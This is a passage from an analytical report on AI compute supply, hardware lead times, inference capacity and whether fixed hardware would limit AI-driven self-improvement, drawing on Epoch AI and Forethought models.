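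Taking the minimum is sound, but these growth rates do not measure comparable things. The 28 percent is the improvement in each new chip's memory, which leaves out the much larger number of chips companies install each year. The energy figure seems to describe the power system as a whole better than the part AI companies can buy. OpenAI's data centers alone had about 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

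Patel's interviewer made a similar criticism in March. He said that for years people had predicted that one shortage or another would cap AI computing, and that companies had then found a way around it, for example by generating their own power when the grid was too slow. Patel thinks the next few shortages will be harder to escape. He argued that the earlier ones were in packaging lines, power plants and data centers, which are simpler to build than chip factories, and that AI companies could meanwhile take wafers and memory from phones and PCs. By 2026 they had already taken much of that supply.

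That explains both records. A shortage is easy to overestimate when buyers can pay for a substitute or displace other buyers, and the workarounds of 2024 and 2025 relied on both. An estimate based on one input, such as the 200 gigawatts a year that EUV machines might support in 2030, is still useful as an upper limit, but it works as a forecast only if power, memory and cleanrooms all keep up.

### Epoch AI's model of lead times

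In September 2025, Epoch AI tried to combine the delays into one prediction. It estimated how long an AI company would need to deploy different amounts of computing hardware, given the main obstacle at each scale.

| Main obstacle | Investment in computing | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About zero |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
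| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Raising investment from $30 million to $300 billion takes four tenfold increases and adds four to five years to the lead time. Epoch AI therefore concluded that each tenfold increase adds roughly a year. But the last one, from $30 billion to $300 billion, adds two to three years by itself, because at that scale a company needs factories that do not exist yet.

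Epoch AI then uses the model to estimate when one company could own a trillion dollars' worth of computing hardware. OpenAI probably had more than $15 billion worth in 2025, and its stock was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would grow about 67-fold and reach a trillion around 2030. Lead times delay the date by about five years, to around 2035. A 67-fold increase is less than two tenfold steps, so adding a year once for each step would delay the date by less than two years. The delay is longer in the model because delays accumulate as the stock grows.

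The delays add up because investors do not know what AI will earn. Growing computing a thousandfold at once would cost at least a thousand times as much, and a mistake would be ruinous. When Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief. Epoch AI expected investors to increase spending about tenfold at a time and to wait for each step to show a return before paying for the next. If each step takes longer to build, evidence about returns arrives later, which delays the next step.

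Epoch AI was confident about the direction of this effect but not its size. Its main rule was that lead times grow by a full year per tenfold increase, but it also said they might grow by only 4 months instead of 8, and it did not explain the difference. It listed ways to shorten the delays, such as applying for permits before securing funding.

### The model against 2026 spending

So far spending has sped up. OpenAI's computing budget for 2026 is about $50 billion, roughly triple what it spent in 2025, according to Epoch AI. The model started from the 2.2-fold growth between mid-2024 and mid-2025. If OpenAI's hardware kept tripling in value each year from $15 billion in mid-2025, it would be worth a trillion dollars in about 2029, earlier than even the projected date without lead times.

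*The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since the release of GPT-4 in 2023, in line with Epoch AI's earlier projection. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle planned almost $700 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to CNAS.

One year of fast growth does not refute the model, because most hardware arriving in 2026 was ordered earlier, and the longest lead times in the table apply to amounts that no single company had yet spent. But it does reveal a gap in the model. Epoch AI treated the time needed to build new hardware as the time a lab needs to get more, but a lab can also take over hardware that somebody else has already built. Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most computing power together probably used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all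 of xAI's first Colossus data center, which has computing power equal to about 300,000 H100 chips, so it did not have to wait for a new building or new chips.

Labs can't keep growing indefinitely by taking a larger share of the world's AI computing power. In an example from Epoch AI, two labs together hold a fifth of that computing power and quadruple theirs each year while the world total triples. Their share would double in 2.5 years and reach about 80 percent within five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the industry. Continued fourfold growth would then require global AI investment to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. OpenAI's forecast already implies a slight slowdown. The company expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, and if that means 12, its capacity will have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2025, compared with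 threefold before.

The evidence for the argument about uncertain returns is mixed. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines a $50 billion construction program that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when it had less than $9 billion in annualized revenue. Lenders provided nearly $50 billion in debt, much of it before Anthropic's revenue took off. About $34.5 billion was for Google TPUs and $15.2 billion was for five data centers. Several developers are building the data centers at the same time, which is another way to keep delays from adding up.

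The lenders paid in steps, as the 2025 model predicted, releasing money for the TPUs around 16 times over a little more than a year. But they tied each release to the delivery of hardware that could serve as collateral, without waiting to see whether the previous batch had earned a profit. They still charged for the uncertainty. The debt that the chip designer Broadcom did not guarantee pays 8.5 percent, while most of the guaranteed debt pays 5.75 percent, though some of that gap reflects the order in which the lenders are repaid.

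This is one deal, for one of the industry's fastest-growing companies. The Information describes capital, rather than computing hardware, as the emerging bottleneck, since building 156 gigawatts by 2030 could cost about $7 trillion. Lenders who accept a $50 billion risk might refuse one a hundred times larger.

Caution seems to matter more among the suppliers. TSMC's chief executive said he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real. Patel describes a chain in which each company builds a little less than its customers ask for. OpenAI and Anthropic know how much computing they need, Nvidia plans for slightly less, and its suppliers plan for still less, sometimes half. Because a finished system needs parts from all of them, the most cautious supplier limits how many systems can be built.

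### Hardware after a jump, month by month

Suppose a capability jump came in December 2026 and buyers immediately wanted far more hardware. Four sources would add to the total computing power, each starting at a different time. The figures below are in H100-equivalents, each equal to the peak computing power of one Nvidia H100.

The installed base would be about 40 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. Epoch AI estimated that 12 to 16 million were running at the end of 2025, out of about 20 million sold, and that capacity would grow two- to threefold in 2026, which gives 32 to 48 million if we start from 16 million. The 24 million added in 2026 would need about 27 gigawatts at the ratio of chips to power in OpenAI's data centers. That is reasonably close to Patel's 20 gigawatts for the United States alone, because newer chips need less power for the same work.

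The committed pipeline adds 50 million in the first year, which keeps growth near the lower end of the same two- to threefold range. The 50 million figure is fairly safe because companies have already placed most of the orders and begun most of the buildings. In its chip industry outlook, Deloitte considered 2026 settled for the same reason, but warned that 2027 and 2028 could turn out very differently if returns disappointed or power ran short. For later years, the example uses illustrative assumptions that the pipeline adds 80, 110 and 140 million.

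Chips from reallocated wafers start to arrive after six to nine months, and this scenario assumes month 8. Based on figures from Patel's interview, a Rubin chip does about five times as many calculations a second as an H100. Reallocating a quarter of the phone makers' 3-nanometer wafers could yield 700,000 extra Rubin chips, which would add about 3.5 million H100-equivalents, or 15 percent of what the world added in 2026.

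Memory would probably not limit that amount. Chiam and colleagues calculated that a 25 percent cut in shipments of consumer devices would free ordinary memory equal to nearly 80 percent of the year's high-bandwidth memory, counted in bits. High-bandwidth memory takes three to four times as many wafers per bit, so the freed capacity could make about 20 to 27 percent more of it. The supply of wafers for the AI chips themselves would therefore limit the gain, if there were enough packaging capacity. The example allows 6 million chips a year, including those made on older processes. That may be generous, since AI was already due to take most of the 3-nanometer supply in 2027.

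New factories take the longest. CNAS estimates two to four years to build one, and TSMC allows another one to two years to reach full output. The example assumes, for illustration, that factories ordered in month 0 deliver their first chips in month 30 and that output then rises evenly to 60 million H100-equivalents a year by month 48. Rush orders might not go to the front of the queue, because TSMC's planned fourth Arizona factory was fully booked before construction began.

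| Month | Installed at the start | Committed pipeline | Reallocated output | New factories | Total (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| 6 | 40 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| 12 | 40 | 50 | 2 | 0 | 92 |
| 24 | 40 | 130 | 8 | 0 | 178 |
| 48 | 40 | 380 | 20 | 45 | 485 |

In month 6 the world has 50 percent more hardware than on the day of the jump, but the jump caused none of the increase. Nearly all the new chips were already in production or waiting for installation. By month 12 the total has more than doubled to 92 million H100-equivalents, but only 2 million of them are a response to the jump. By month 24 the response is 8 million out of 178 million, or about 4 percent. New factories make a visible difference only in the fourth year. In month 48, about 65 million of the 485 million H100-equivalents, or 13 percent, exist because of the jump.

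Doubling the size of the new factories would raise the last total to 530 million and leave the first three rows after month 0 unchanged. The results for the first two years depend far more on the pipeline. If the pipeline delivered only 30 million in its first year, the total in month 12 would be 72 million, and buyers could do nothing after the jump to make up the difference in time. The example also ignores old chips that owners retire. These are world totals, so a single developer could grow much faster by renting or buying other companies' share.

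### Halving one delay

Suppose equipment for packaging lines arrived in four months instead of eight. If wafers and memory are the scarcest inputs, every total in the table would stay the same, because the new lines would have nothing extra to package. A customer short only of packaging would gain, but just until it ran out of memory or wafers.

Building processor factories twice as fast would not help much by itself either. The first extra dies would appear in month 15 instead of month 30, but the memory factories ordered on the same day would still open in month 30. The total would remain 178 million in month 24 and 485 million in month 48, unless memory makers took even more capacity from phones and PCs.

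If processor and memory factories both took half the time, and packaging and power kept up, the extra output would begin in month 15 and reach 60 million a year by month 24. The total would be about 200 million in month 24 and 582 million in month 48, gains of 12 and 20 percent, respectively. The totals for months 6 and 12 would not change, because even the faster factories would not have opened by then.

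Halving the 14 to 20 weeks that an advanced wafer spends in an existing factory would deliver the reallocated chips about two months sooner and raise the total in month 12 from 92 to 93 million. This gain would come only once, because a factory whose machines are all busy would finish each wafer sooner but would not finish more wafers a week.

Sites with power could also be the scarcest input. Suppose that by month 12 developers had finished enough of them for only 40 million of the 52 million H100-equivalents that arrived during the year. The total running would be 80 million, with the other 12 million in storage. Halving construction time could then bring up to 12 million more into use, after which chip supply would be the limit again.

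## How far can a better algorithm go on hardware already installed?

In the example of a jump in December 2026, the world's AI hardware takes four years to grow from 40 million H100-equivalents to 485 million. An algorithm that cut the computing needed for every task to a tenth would immediately let the original 40 million do the work of 400 million.

Algorithmic improvements rarely speed up every part of a task. Many developers probably already use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several words ahead and the large model checks them all at once. Epoch AI estimates that this triples the speed at which chips write answers but raises their total output only 1.6- to 2-fold, because it doesn't speed up reading the user's input.

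Tenfold gains have so far taken years. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the price per token for a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Better chips and competition between providers presumably account for part of that drop, so the algorithms alone achieved less.

### Cheaper models and costlier ones

A jump might instead produce a model that can do new things but needs more computation for each answer. If it needed ten times as much, chips that ran 10 million copies of the old model would run 1 million copies of the new one. To run more copies, the developer would have to wait for more hardware or find a more efficient version.

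Cheaper models have tended to follow costly ones quickly. Patel said in March that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was far better than GPT-4, from 2023, and cheaper to run, so an H100 could produce more and better text with it. By May 2026, Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model that anyone can download, scored close to GPT-5's score from nine months earlier on Epoch AI's index of capabilities. Its price was less than a seventh of that of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's April model. If a jump produced a costly model, a cheaper one might arrive well before a new chip factory could.

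Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, expresses the hardware limit as a condition. A developer can deploy a capability x at time t only if

C_req(x, t) ≤ C_phys(t),

where C_req is the computing that the capability requires and C_phys is the computing that existing infrastructure supports. Better algorithms lower the left side, and construction raises the right.

To illustrate, Burtsev assumes that superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing as human-level AI and that physical capacity grows about 28 percent a year (a continuous rate of 0.25). The three cases differ in *headroom*, which is the available computing divided by the required computing when software reaches human level. In all three, software alone would take 11.8 years to go from human level to superintelligence. The table shows how long the hardware would take to be ready, at Burtsev's growth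 rate and at a much faster one.

| Headroom at human level | Hardware grows 28% a year | Hardware triples every year |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 years | 2.3 years |
| 2 | 16 years | 3.6 years |
| 0.75 | 20 years | 4.5 years |

If the stock of hardware grows 28 percent a year, it stays ahead of software in the first case but delays superintelligence by about four years in the second and eight in the third. The stock grew much faster in 2025, when it tripled. Josh You of Epoch AI found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the stock kept tripling every year, the hardware for superintelligence would be ready years before the software in all three cases, though in the third, hardware would delay human-level AI by about three months.

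In a sudden takeoff, the growth rate of the computing stock hardly matters. Burtsev's fastest scenario goes from human-level AI to superintelligence in less than half a year, during which the stock would grow by 12 percent at the slower rate and 64 percent at the faster one. To reach the hundredfold increase in effective computing that the scenario assumes, a developer would have to start with 60 to 90 times the computing that human-level AI required, or get most of the increase from better algorithms. Burtsev chose the factor of 100 for illustration, and nobody knows the real one.

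### What the installed chips are doing

The older *Compute Forecast* from AI 2027 projected that the stock would grow 2.25-fold a year and reach 100 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027. That implies about 44 million at the end of 2026, close to the estimate of 40 million for that December.

Epoch AI cautions in *AI Chip Sales* that a chip's real performance can differ from its peak speed, which H100-equivalents measure. The difference matters for AI agents because they carry out long tasks and depend heavily on memory. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li used an index that also accounts for memory and the links between chips, and found that the world's capacity to run agents grew nearly twice as much as its calculating speed, which rose 2.6-fold.

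The five developers with the most computing power used about 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

| Developer | Estimate for December 2025 (millions of H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

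Epoch AI reports that OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly between research and serving users in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024. Most of the 2024 research computing went to experiments rather than final training runs. Other labs follow a similar pattern, but less is known about how they divide chips between research and users.

Other companies use the rest of the world's AI computing. Epoch AI thinks much of it goes to smaller developers of language models, to image and audio generators, and to the recommendation systems behind social media feeds. Outside estimates for mid-2025 suggest that Meta split its own chips about equally between recommendations and advanced AI.

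### How many copies could run

Suppose developers devote a fifth of the world's AI computing, or 8 million H100-equivalents, to running one capable agent. Epoch AI did a calculation for about that much hardware, the 3.4 million Nvidia GB200 and GB300 Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025. The calculation assumes that all of them run Kimi K2.6 and that each user receives at least 35 tokens a second, roughly the slowest speed people find acceptable.

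These chips work in racks of 72, and each rack handles many requests at once. A request with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 tokens of output takes about 1.5 milliseconds of a GB200 rack's computing time, so the rack can write at most 1,000 ÷ 0.0015, or about 670,000, tokens a second. Epoch AI compared its model with 111 measured runs and lowered the estimate to about 400,000.

Longer inputs take far more computing, because the model relates each token to the ones before it. All the Blackwell chips could generate 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000 tokens of input per request, 6 billion with 25,000, a typical length for coding agents, and only 500 million with 128,000. Dividing each total by 35 tokens a second per copy gives the number of copies that can run at once. The table also shows the result if each token took a tenth or ten times as much computing.

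| Input per request | A tenth of the computing per token | Same computing as Kimi K2.6 | Ten times the computing per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 5.7 billion copies | 570 million | 57 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 1.7 billion | 170 million | 17 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 140 million | 14 million | 1.4 million |

The most capable models probably fall between the last two columns. GPT-5.5 cost 7.5 times as much per token as Kimi K2.6, but Epoch AI guesses that half of OpenAI's price is profit margin, while Kimi sells at close to cost. That would make GPT-5.5 about four times as expensive to run, so the same chips could run between 4 million and 150 million copies of it.

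Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, reach similar numbers with a different method. From projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, they estimate that the chips made over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents with today's best models, and billions with cheaper ones.

The figures for long inputs may be too low. Epoch AI treats every request as new, but an agent resends mostly the same text at each step, and SemiAnalysis notes that a well-designed system can keep the earlier results instead of recalculating them. Agents also spend time waiting for programs to run or web pages to load, so the same chips can run more copies. But older chips handle large models much worse than Blackwell does, so a fifth of the world's stock would match these figures only if it consisted mostly of newer chips.

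The computing needed for a task also depends on how many tokens the model uses. A copy of the model takes about eight hours to finish a task that requires 1 million output tokens. If a better algorithm cut that to 100,000 tokens, the chips would run the same number of copies, but each would finish ten times as many tasks a day.

A copy can work 168 hours a week, so even 14 million copies would work as many hours as 59 million people with 40-hour jobs. But hours are a poor measure of output. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee, according to the organization's *Our latest work*. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch AI's capability index. An algorithmic advance that closed that gap would make the copies already running far more useful.

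If a model needed a thousand times as much computing per token as Kimi K2.6, the same chips could still run 14,000 copies of it on the longest inputs. That would be far too few to serve the public but enough to staff a large research organization.

### Moving chips between uses

A developer with a fixed number of chips has to take computing from other work to serve a new model that needs a lot of it. It could start with its own research. A company that splits its chips evenly between research and serving users, as OpenAI did in 2025, can at most double what it serves by stopping all research, but it would give up the work most likely to reduce the computing the model needs.

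An AI company could also cut back its less valuable products. During the shortage of 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting new users for Sora, its video generator, according to Krohn's *Tokenmaxxing vs AI Hardware Bottlenecks*. Anthropic reduced its customers' quotas at busy hours and encouraged them to work at other times. Developers told Scientific American, in *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*, that usage limits and blocked outside tools looked like signs of scarce computing.

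The largest source of extra computing is other companies' chips. The five leading developers used about 6 million of the 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025, so taking over all the rest would have multiplied their computing by 2 to 2.6, but it would have shut down every other use of AI chips. If they had also stopped all research, and if each had been splitting its chips evenly between research and serving users, as OpenAI did, they could have served four to five times as much. That is about half the gain from a tenfold better algorithm.

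To get those chips, a developer has to outbid the companies renting them, and rental prices suggest that this has already begun. By March 2026, some AI labs had signed two- to three-year contracts for Nvidia's H100 at up to $2.40 an hour, while owning and running the chip costs $1.40 an hour by Patel's estimate. Nvidia introduced the H100 in 2022, and each newer generation does much more work for the money, which could have pushed its rent below that cost. In an example Patel gave, the price drops from $2 an hour in 2024 to $1 in 2026 and $0.70 in 2027. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that prices for an hour of chip time across the industry had risen about 30 percent that year.

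Patel argues that when chips are scarce, their price depends on how much money a customer can make with them. Better models let an old chip earn more, so its rent goes up. The $2.40 is the highest price among the deals he had seen, and he did not clearly identify the buyers. The effect of better models is also hard to separate from that of the shortage, which would have pushed up rents even if models had stopped improving. After a sudden advance, both would raise rents. Every installed chip would immediately be worth more, and companies with less profitable uses would struggle to keep theirs.

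It is less clear which models customers would choose as prices rose. Epoch AI expects everyday users to move to smaller, cheaper models and leave the largest ones to work such as coding, where the results justify the cost. Patel's interviewer suggested the opposite, that customers already paying more for chips will spend a little extra on the best model. That argument holds if the better model takes the same chip time. In the example Patel then gave, it takes twice as much, so higher chip rents add twice as much to its cost, which favors Epoch AI's view.

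Long contracts slow all of this down. Most of OpenAI's computing is on five-year contracts, Patel said, and more than 98 percent of CoreWeave's is on contracts longer than three years. A cloud company can't raise the price of those chips or give them to a higher bidder until the contract ends. Few contracts end in any given year because most of the hardware is new. If the stock of chips triples every year, only about 4 percent of it is more than three years old. The H100s that changed hands in 2026 came mostly from smaller cloud companies, which had rented them out for shorter periods.

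A developer can get around the contracts in two ways. One is to rent from a company that owns more computing than it needs. Anthropic's deal for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 costs up to $15 billion a year, more than Anthropic spent on all its computing in 2025. The other is to let a cloud company run the model on its own chips and share the revenue, as Anthropic does with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest cloud companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, so a few agreements could bring a new model to many more chips.

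### Delays that remain with enough chips

Some algorithms change only how chips run an existing model, and a developer can install them almost immediately. Others change how the developer trains the model, so they take effect only after a new training run, for which Forethought allows about three months. A lab with a million H100-equivalents could do dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once and so try several versions, but it would still have to wait for them to finish.

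The developer then has to test the model and fit it into its products. There is little public data on how long this takes. Burtsev assumes that an improvement in AI takes half a year to affect the speed of further AI research, including the time for training, testing and putting the new system to work. Burtsev calls this figure plausible, but it is not a measurement.

A new model can reach consumers quickly. OpenAI has about a billion users, who can try a better model by opening the app they already have. Organizations take longer, because they have to decide which work to hand over, check the results and change how their employees do the rest.

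Software development is the best case for fast adoption of AI. The technology analyst Benedict Evans, in *Ways to think about token pricing*, attributes the computing shortage in the first half of 2026 to sudden demand from software development. Even so, only about 47 percent of developers in a survey by the programming site Stack Overflow used AI daily in mid-2025, two and a half years after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Adoption in other professions presumably takes longer.

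Adoption can also speed up sharply once a product works well. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly close to $45 billion by May. In October Epoch AI reported that near-daily use of AI had more than doubled. An advance that made agents reliable could therefore spread faster than earlier improvements did, at least among companies that already use agents.

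Those companies could use all the capacity of the installed chips by themselves. Epoch AI estimated that software developers would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second if those who used AI daily in 2025 used it as heavily as Meta employees do, or as heavily as Apple allows some of its engineers to. With the longest inputs, all the Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could generate only 500 million a second.

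Demand is also growing faster than hardware capacity. The number of tokens that AI companies process has been growing about tenfold a year, while the chips' capacity to run a model of fixed size grows about 3.4-fold. If both trends continued, a tenfold cut in the computing needed per token would cover the difference for about two years. That period could be longer, because some of the growth in tokens comes from small models that need little computing, or shorter, because people would use more tokens if they were cheaper.

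## Would fixed hardware stop AI from speeding up its own research?

AI systems already write most of the code at the companies that build them, and each better system can take over more of the research. This cycle might speed up AI progress without new hardware, in which case the long time it takes to build a chip factory would not slow it down. The main doubt is whether AI researchers would have enough chips for their experiments.

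### Three feedback loops

Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of Forethought describe three ways AI could help build better AI. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, training data and the methods that adapt a model after its main training. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over research and design at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, so the same factories make better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run more factories.

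| Loop | Main delay in each round | Length of the delay | Chance that the loop alone would accelerate | Possible gain in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new model | About 3 months, less for fine-tuning | 50% | About a trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Bringing new technology into factories and printing the chips | Many months | 65% | About a millionfold |
| Chip production | Building new factories | Years | 80% | About 100,000-fold |

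The chances are rough guesses and leave out obstacles such as regulation. The last column estimates how far each loop could go before reaching physical limits if it used only energy captured on Earth.

A *software intelligence explosion* is accelerating AI progress driven by the software loop alone. If each round takes three months, the loop could run eight times in two years, the minimum time TSMC needs to build a factory. Davidson and his colleagues also expect AI to automate software research first, because the work is entirely digital and AI companies can record their own staff doing it. The chip production loop is the slowest but the most likely to accelerate eventually, since robots that could make everything a factory needs could also make more robots.

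### Harder ideas and thinly spread chips

Researchers usually find the easiest improvements first, so each further gain takes more work. The software loop accelerates only if AI's research effort grows faster than the difficulty. The usual measure is *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. If AI does all the research, doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Each doubling then takes as long as the last if *r* is 1, less time if *r* is above 1, and more time if *r* is below 1.

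Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI research. Their coauthors include Davidson, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and people at OpenAI and Anthropic. In their worked example, the first doubling of efficiency takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 76 percent as long as the one before. Nine doublings take about 17 months, by which point progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

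The example leaves out any shortage of computing or data, and the value of r is uncertain. For two of the three fields, the 90 percent range extends below 1, in one case down to 0.38. The estimates also come from a period when researchers had more chips every year. Some algorithms, including the transformer design behind today's language models, help much more at large scale, so part of the measured progress may have depended on growing hardware. If so, r would be lower with fixed hardware. But most estimates omit the gains that developers make after a model's main training run, and including them would raise r.

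Chips could limit how much AI speeds up its own research even if experiments needed no compute, because AI researchers run on chips too. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) separates two kinds of progress. AI can learn to do a larger share of research tasks, or it can do more work per chip on the tasks it already handles. If AI only learns new tasks, a lab has to spread the same chips over more work. If AI only becomes more efficient, the tasks left to humans limit the pace of research. An explosion needs both kinds of progress to outpace the growing difficulty of research.

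Tadepalli expresses each kind of progress as a ratio that must exceed 1 for an explosion to occur, and estimates 3.45 for learning new tasks but only 1.07 for efficiency. Both ratios exceeded 1 in 49 percent of simulations that varied the inputs across the published evidence, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. The result depends mainly on how fast efficiency is improving, and published estimates of that differ about tenfold. No explosion occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, compared with 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth. The model leaves out the computing that experiments and training need, so its results don't settle the argument about experiments.

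### A ceiling on speed

Developers rarely know whether a new training method works until they test it, which takes chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that experiments took about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. A lab that suddenly had a million AI researchers would have far more ideas to test but the same number of chips.

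Economists often describe such a situation with a *production function with constant elasticity of substitution* (CES), which relates output to two inputs that can partly replace each other. Forethought applies it to AI research:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is the computing available for experiments, and L is the amount of research labor, human or AI. All three equal 1 today. The weight α sets how much computing matters relative to labor, and Forethought uses 0.5. ρ (rho) sets how easily labor can replace computing. At ρ = 1, they are interchangeable. At ρ = 0, each doubling of labor raises the pace by about 41 percent, without limit. If ρ is negative, adding labor can raise the pace only up to a ceiling.

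The pace has a ceiling because a negative power of L shrinks toward zero as L grows, leaving only the computing term. The pace therefore approaches α^(1/ρ) × K. With today's chips, the ceiling is 0.5^(−1), or twice today's pace, if ρ = −1, and 0.5^(−5), or 32 times today's pace, if ρ = −0.2.

The table also gives the pace with 900 times today's labor, rather than the infinite labor used to calculate the ceiling. Forethought uses the 900-fold increase elsewhere to represent full automation, in which 30 AI systems replace each human researcher and each system thinks 30 times as fast. The calculation ignores duplicated work.

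| ρ | Pace with 900 times the labor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 17 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 30 | None |

Estimates of ρ for other parts of the economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15. Researchers at Epoch AI used −0.4, from a study of American manufacturing, and argued that a software explosion would end before efficiency improved tenfold.

### Evidence from AI labs' spending

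Factories are a poor guide to AI research, so Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from AI labs to estimate how easily computing can replace labor. Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Over that period, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If computing can easily replace labor, labs should have responded by buying much more computing per employee.

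They measured this response with the *elasticity of substitution*, the percentage by which computing per employee rises when computing becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to pay. An elasticity below 1 means ρ is negative, which implies a ceiling on speed. Whitfill and Wu estimated 2.58, well above 1, which implies no ceiling.

They then repeated the calculation on the assumption that experiments must grow with the largest training runs, because a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. This time they counted how many full-size experiments each lab could afford, rather than its raw computing. Training runs grew so quickly that the cost of a full-size experiment rose faster than pay, yet labs spent a growing share of their budgets on experiments rather than staff. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero means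 that labor and experiments are useful only in fixed proportions, like drivers and trucks, so more AI researchers on the same chips would add nothing.

The data are too weak to choose between these results. Whitfill and Wu had no figures on research computing for most labs and years, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. The size of this ratio hardly affects the results, but they would change if it varied over time. A constant ratio also implies that every lab could run the same number of full-size experiments every year, and they acknowledge that their second estimate could be badly wrong if this is false. The first estimate is also fragile. When they priced computing differently, it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is slightly below the threshold of 1 but within the margin of error.

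### Can labs get around the shortage?

Davidson expects ρ to be closer to zero in AI research than in manufacturing. The economic estimates come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varied only about twofold, while AI could raise it by a factor of thousands. They also cover the effect of more workers but not of better ones. In a survey Davidson cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the company's best. Labs can also choose methods that need fewer chips, such as improving training data, stopping failed experiments early, or extrapolating from small tests.

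Davidson also argues that a lab can run more experiments without more hardware, because algorithms that are twice as efficient allow twice as many experiments on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu reply that the same gain makes the main training run more powerful. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the main run, the lab can still run only the same number of them.

Davidson replies that, by this argument, algorithmic progress should have slowed over the past ten years. Training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer full-size experiments, yet progress did not slow. This is good evidence against the strictest version of the objection, in which progress depends only on full-size experiments. But total computing power grew throughout those years, so we can't tell from them how research would go if computing power stopped growing.

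Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithms for the first stage of training improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale, so some improvements may be of little use without more chips. In their extreme illustration, capability equals training computing multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, but quality counts only up to the amount of computing. With 10 units of computing, raising quality from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, and raising it to 1,000 adds nothing more. They also suggest a more hopeful explanation for the gap between large and small scale. Labs may have looked for methods that work at large scale because they expected to have more chips, and they might look for different ones if the supply were fixed.

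AI might also speed up only part of the work. If two stages of training use equal amounts of computing and AI reduces one of them to almost none, the total falls by only about half. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", which ends unless AI starts improving the other stage too.

Weighing these arguments in 2025, Davidson thought ρ was most likely between −0.2 and 0. He gave a 10 to 40 percent chance that better software alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold in under a year. He acknowledged that a skeptic could accept a low ceiling and that this position deserved more study.

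### Simulating an explosion on fixed chips

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) estimates how much progress could fit into one year if AI did all the research and the amount of computing stayed constant. In its simulation, full automation immediately makes software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. After that, the returns to software research, r, determine whether progress speeds up or slows down. r starts at a median of 1.2 and falls as software approaches its limits.

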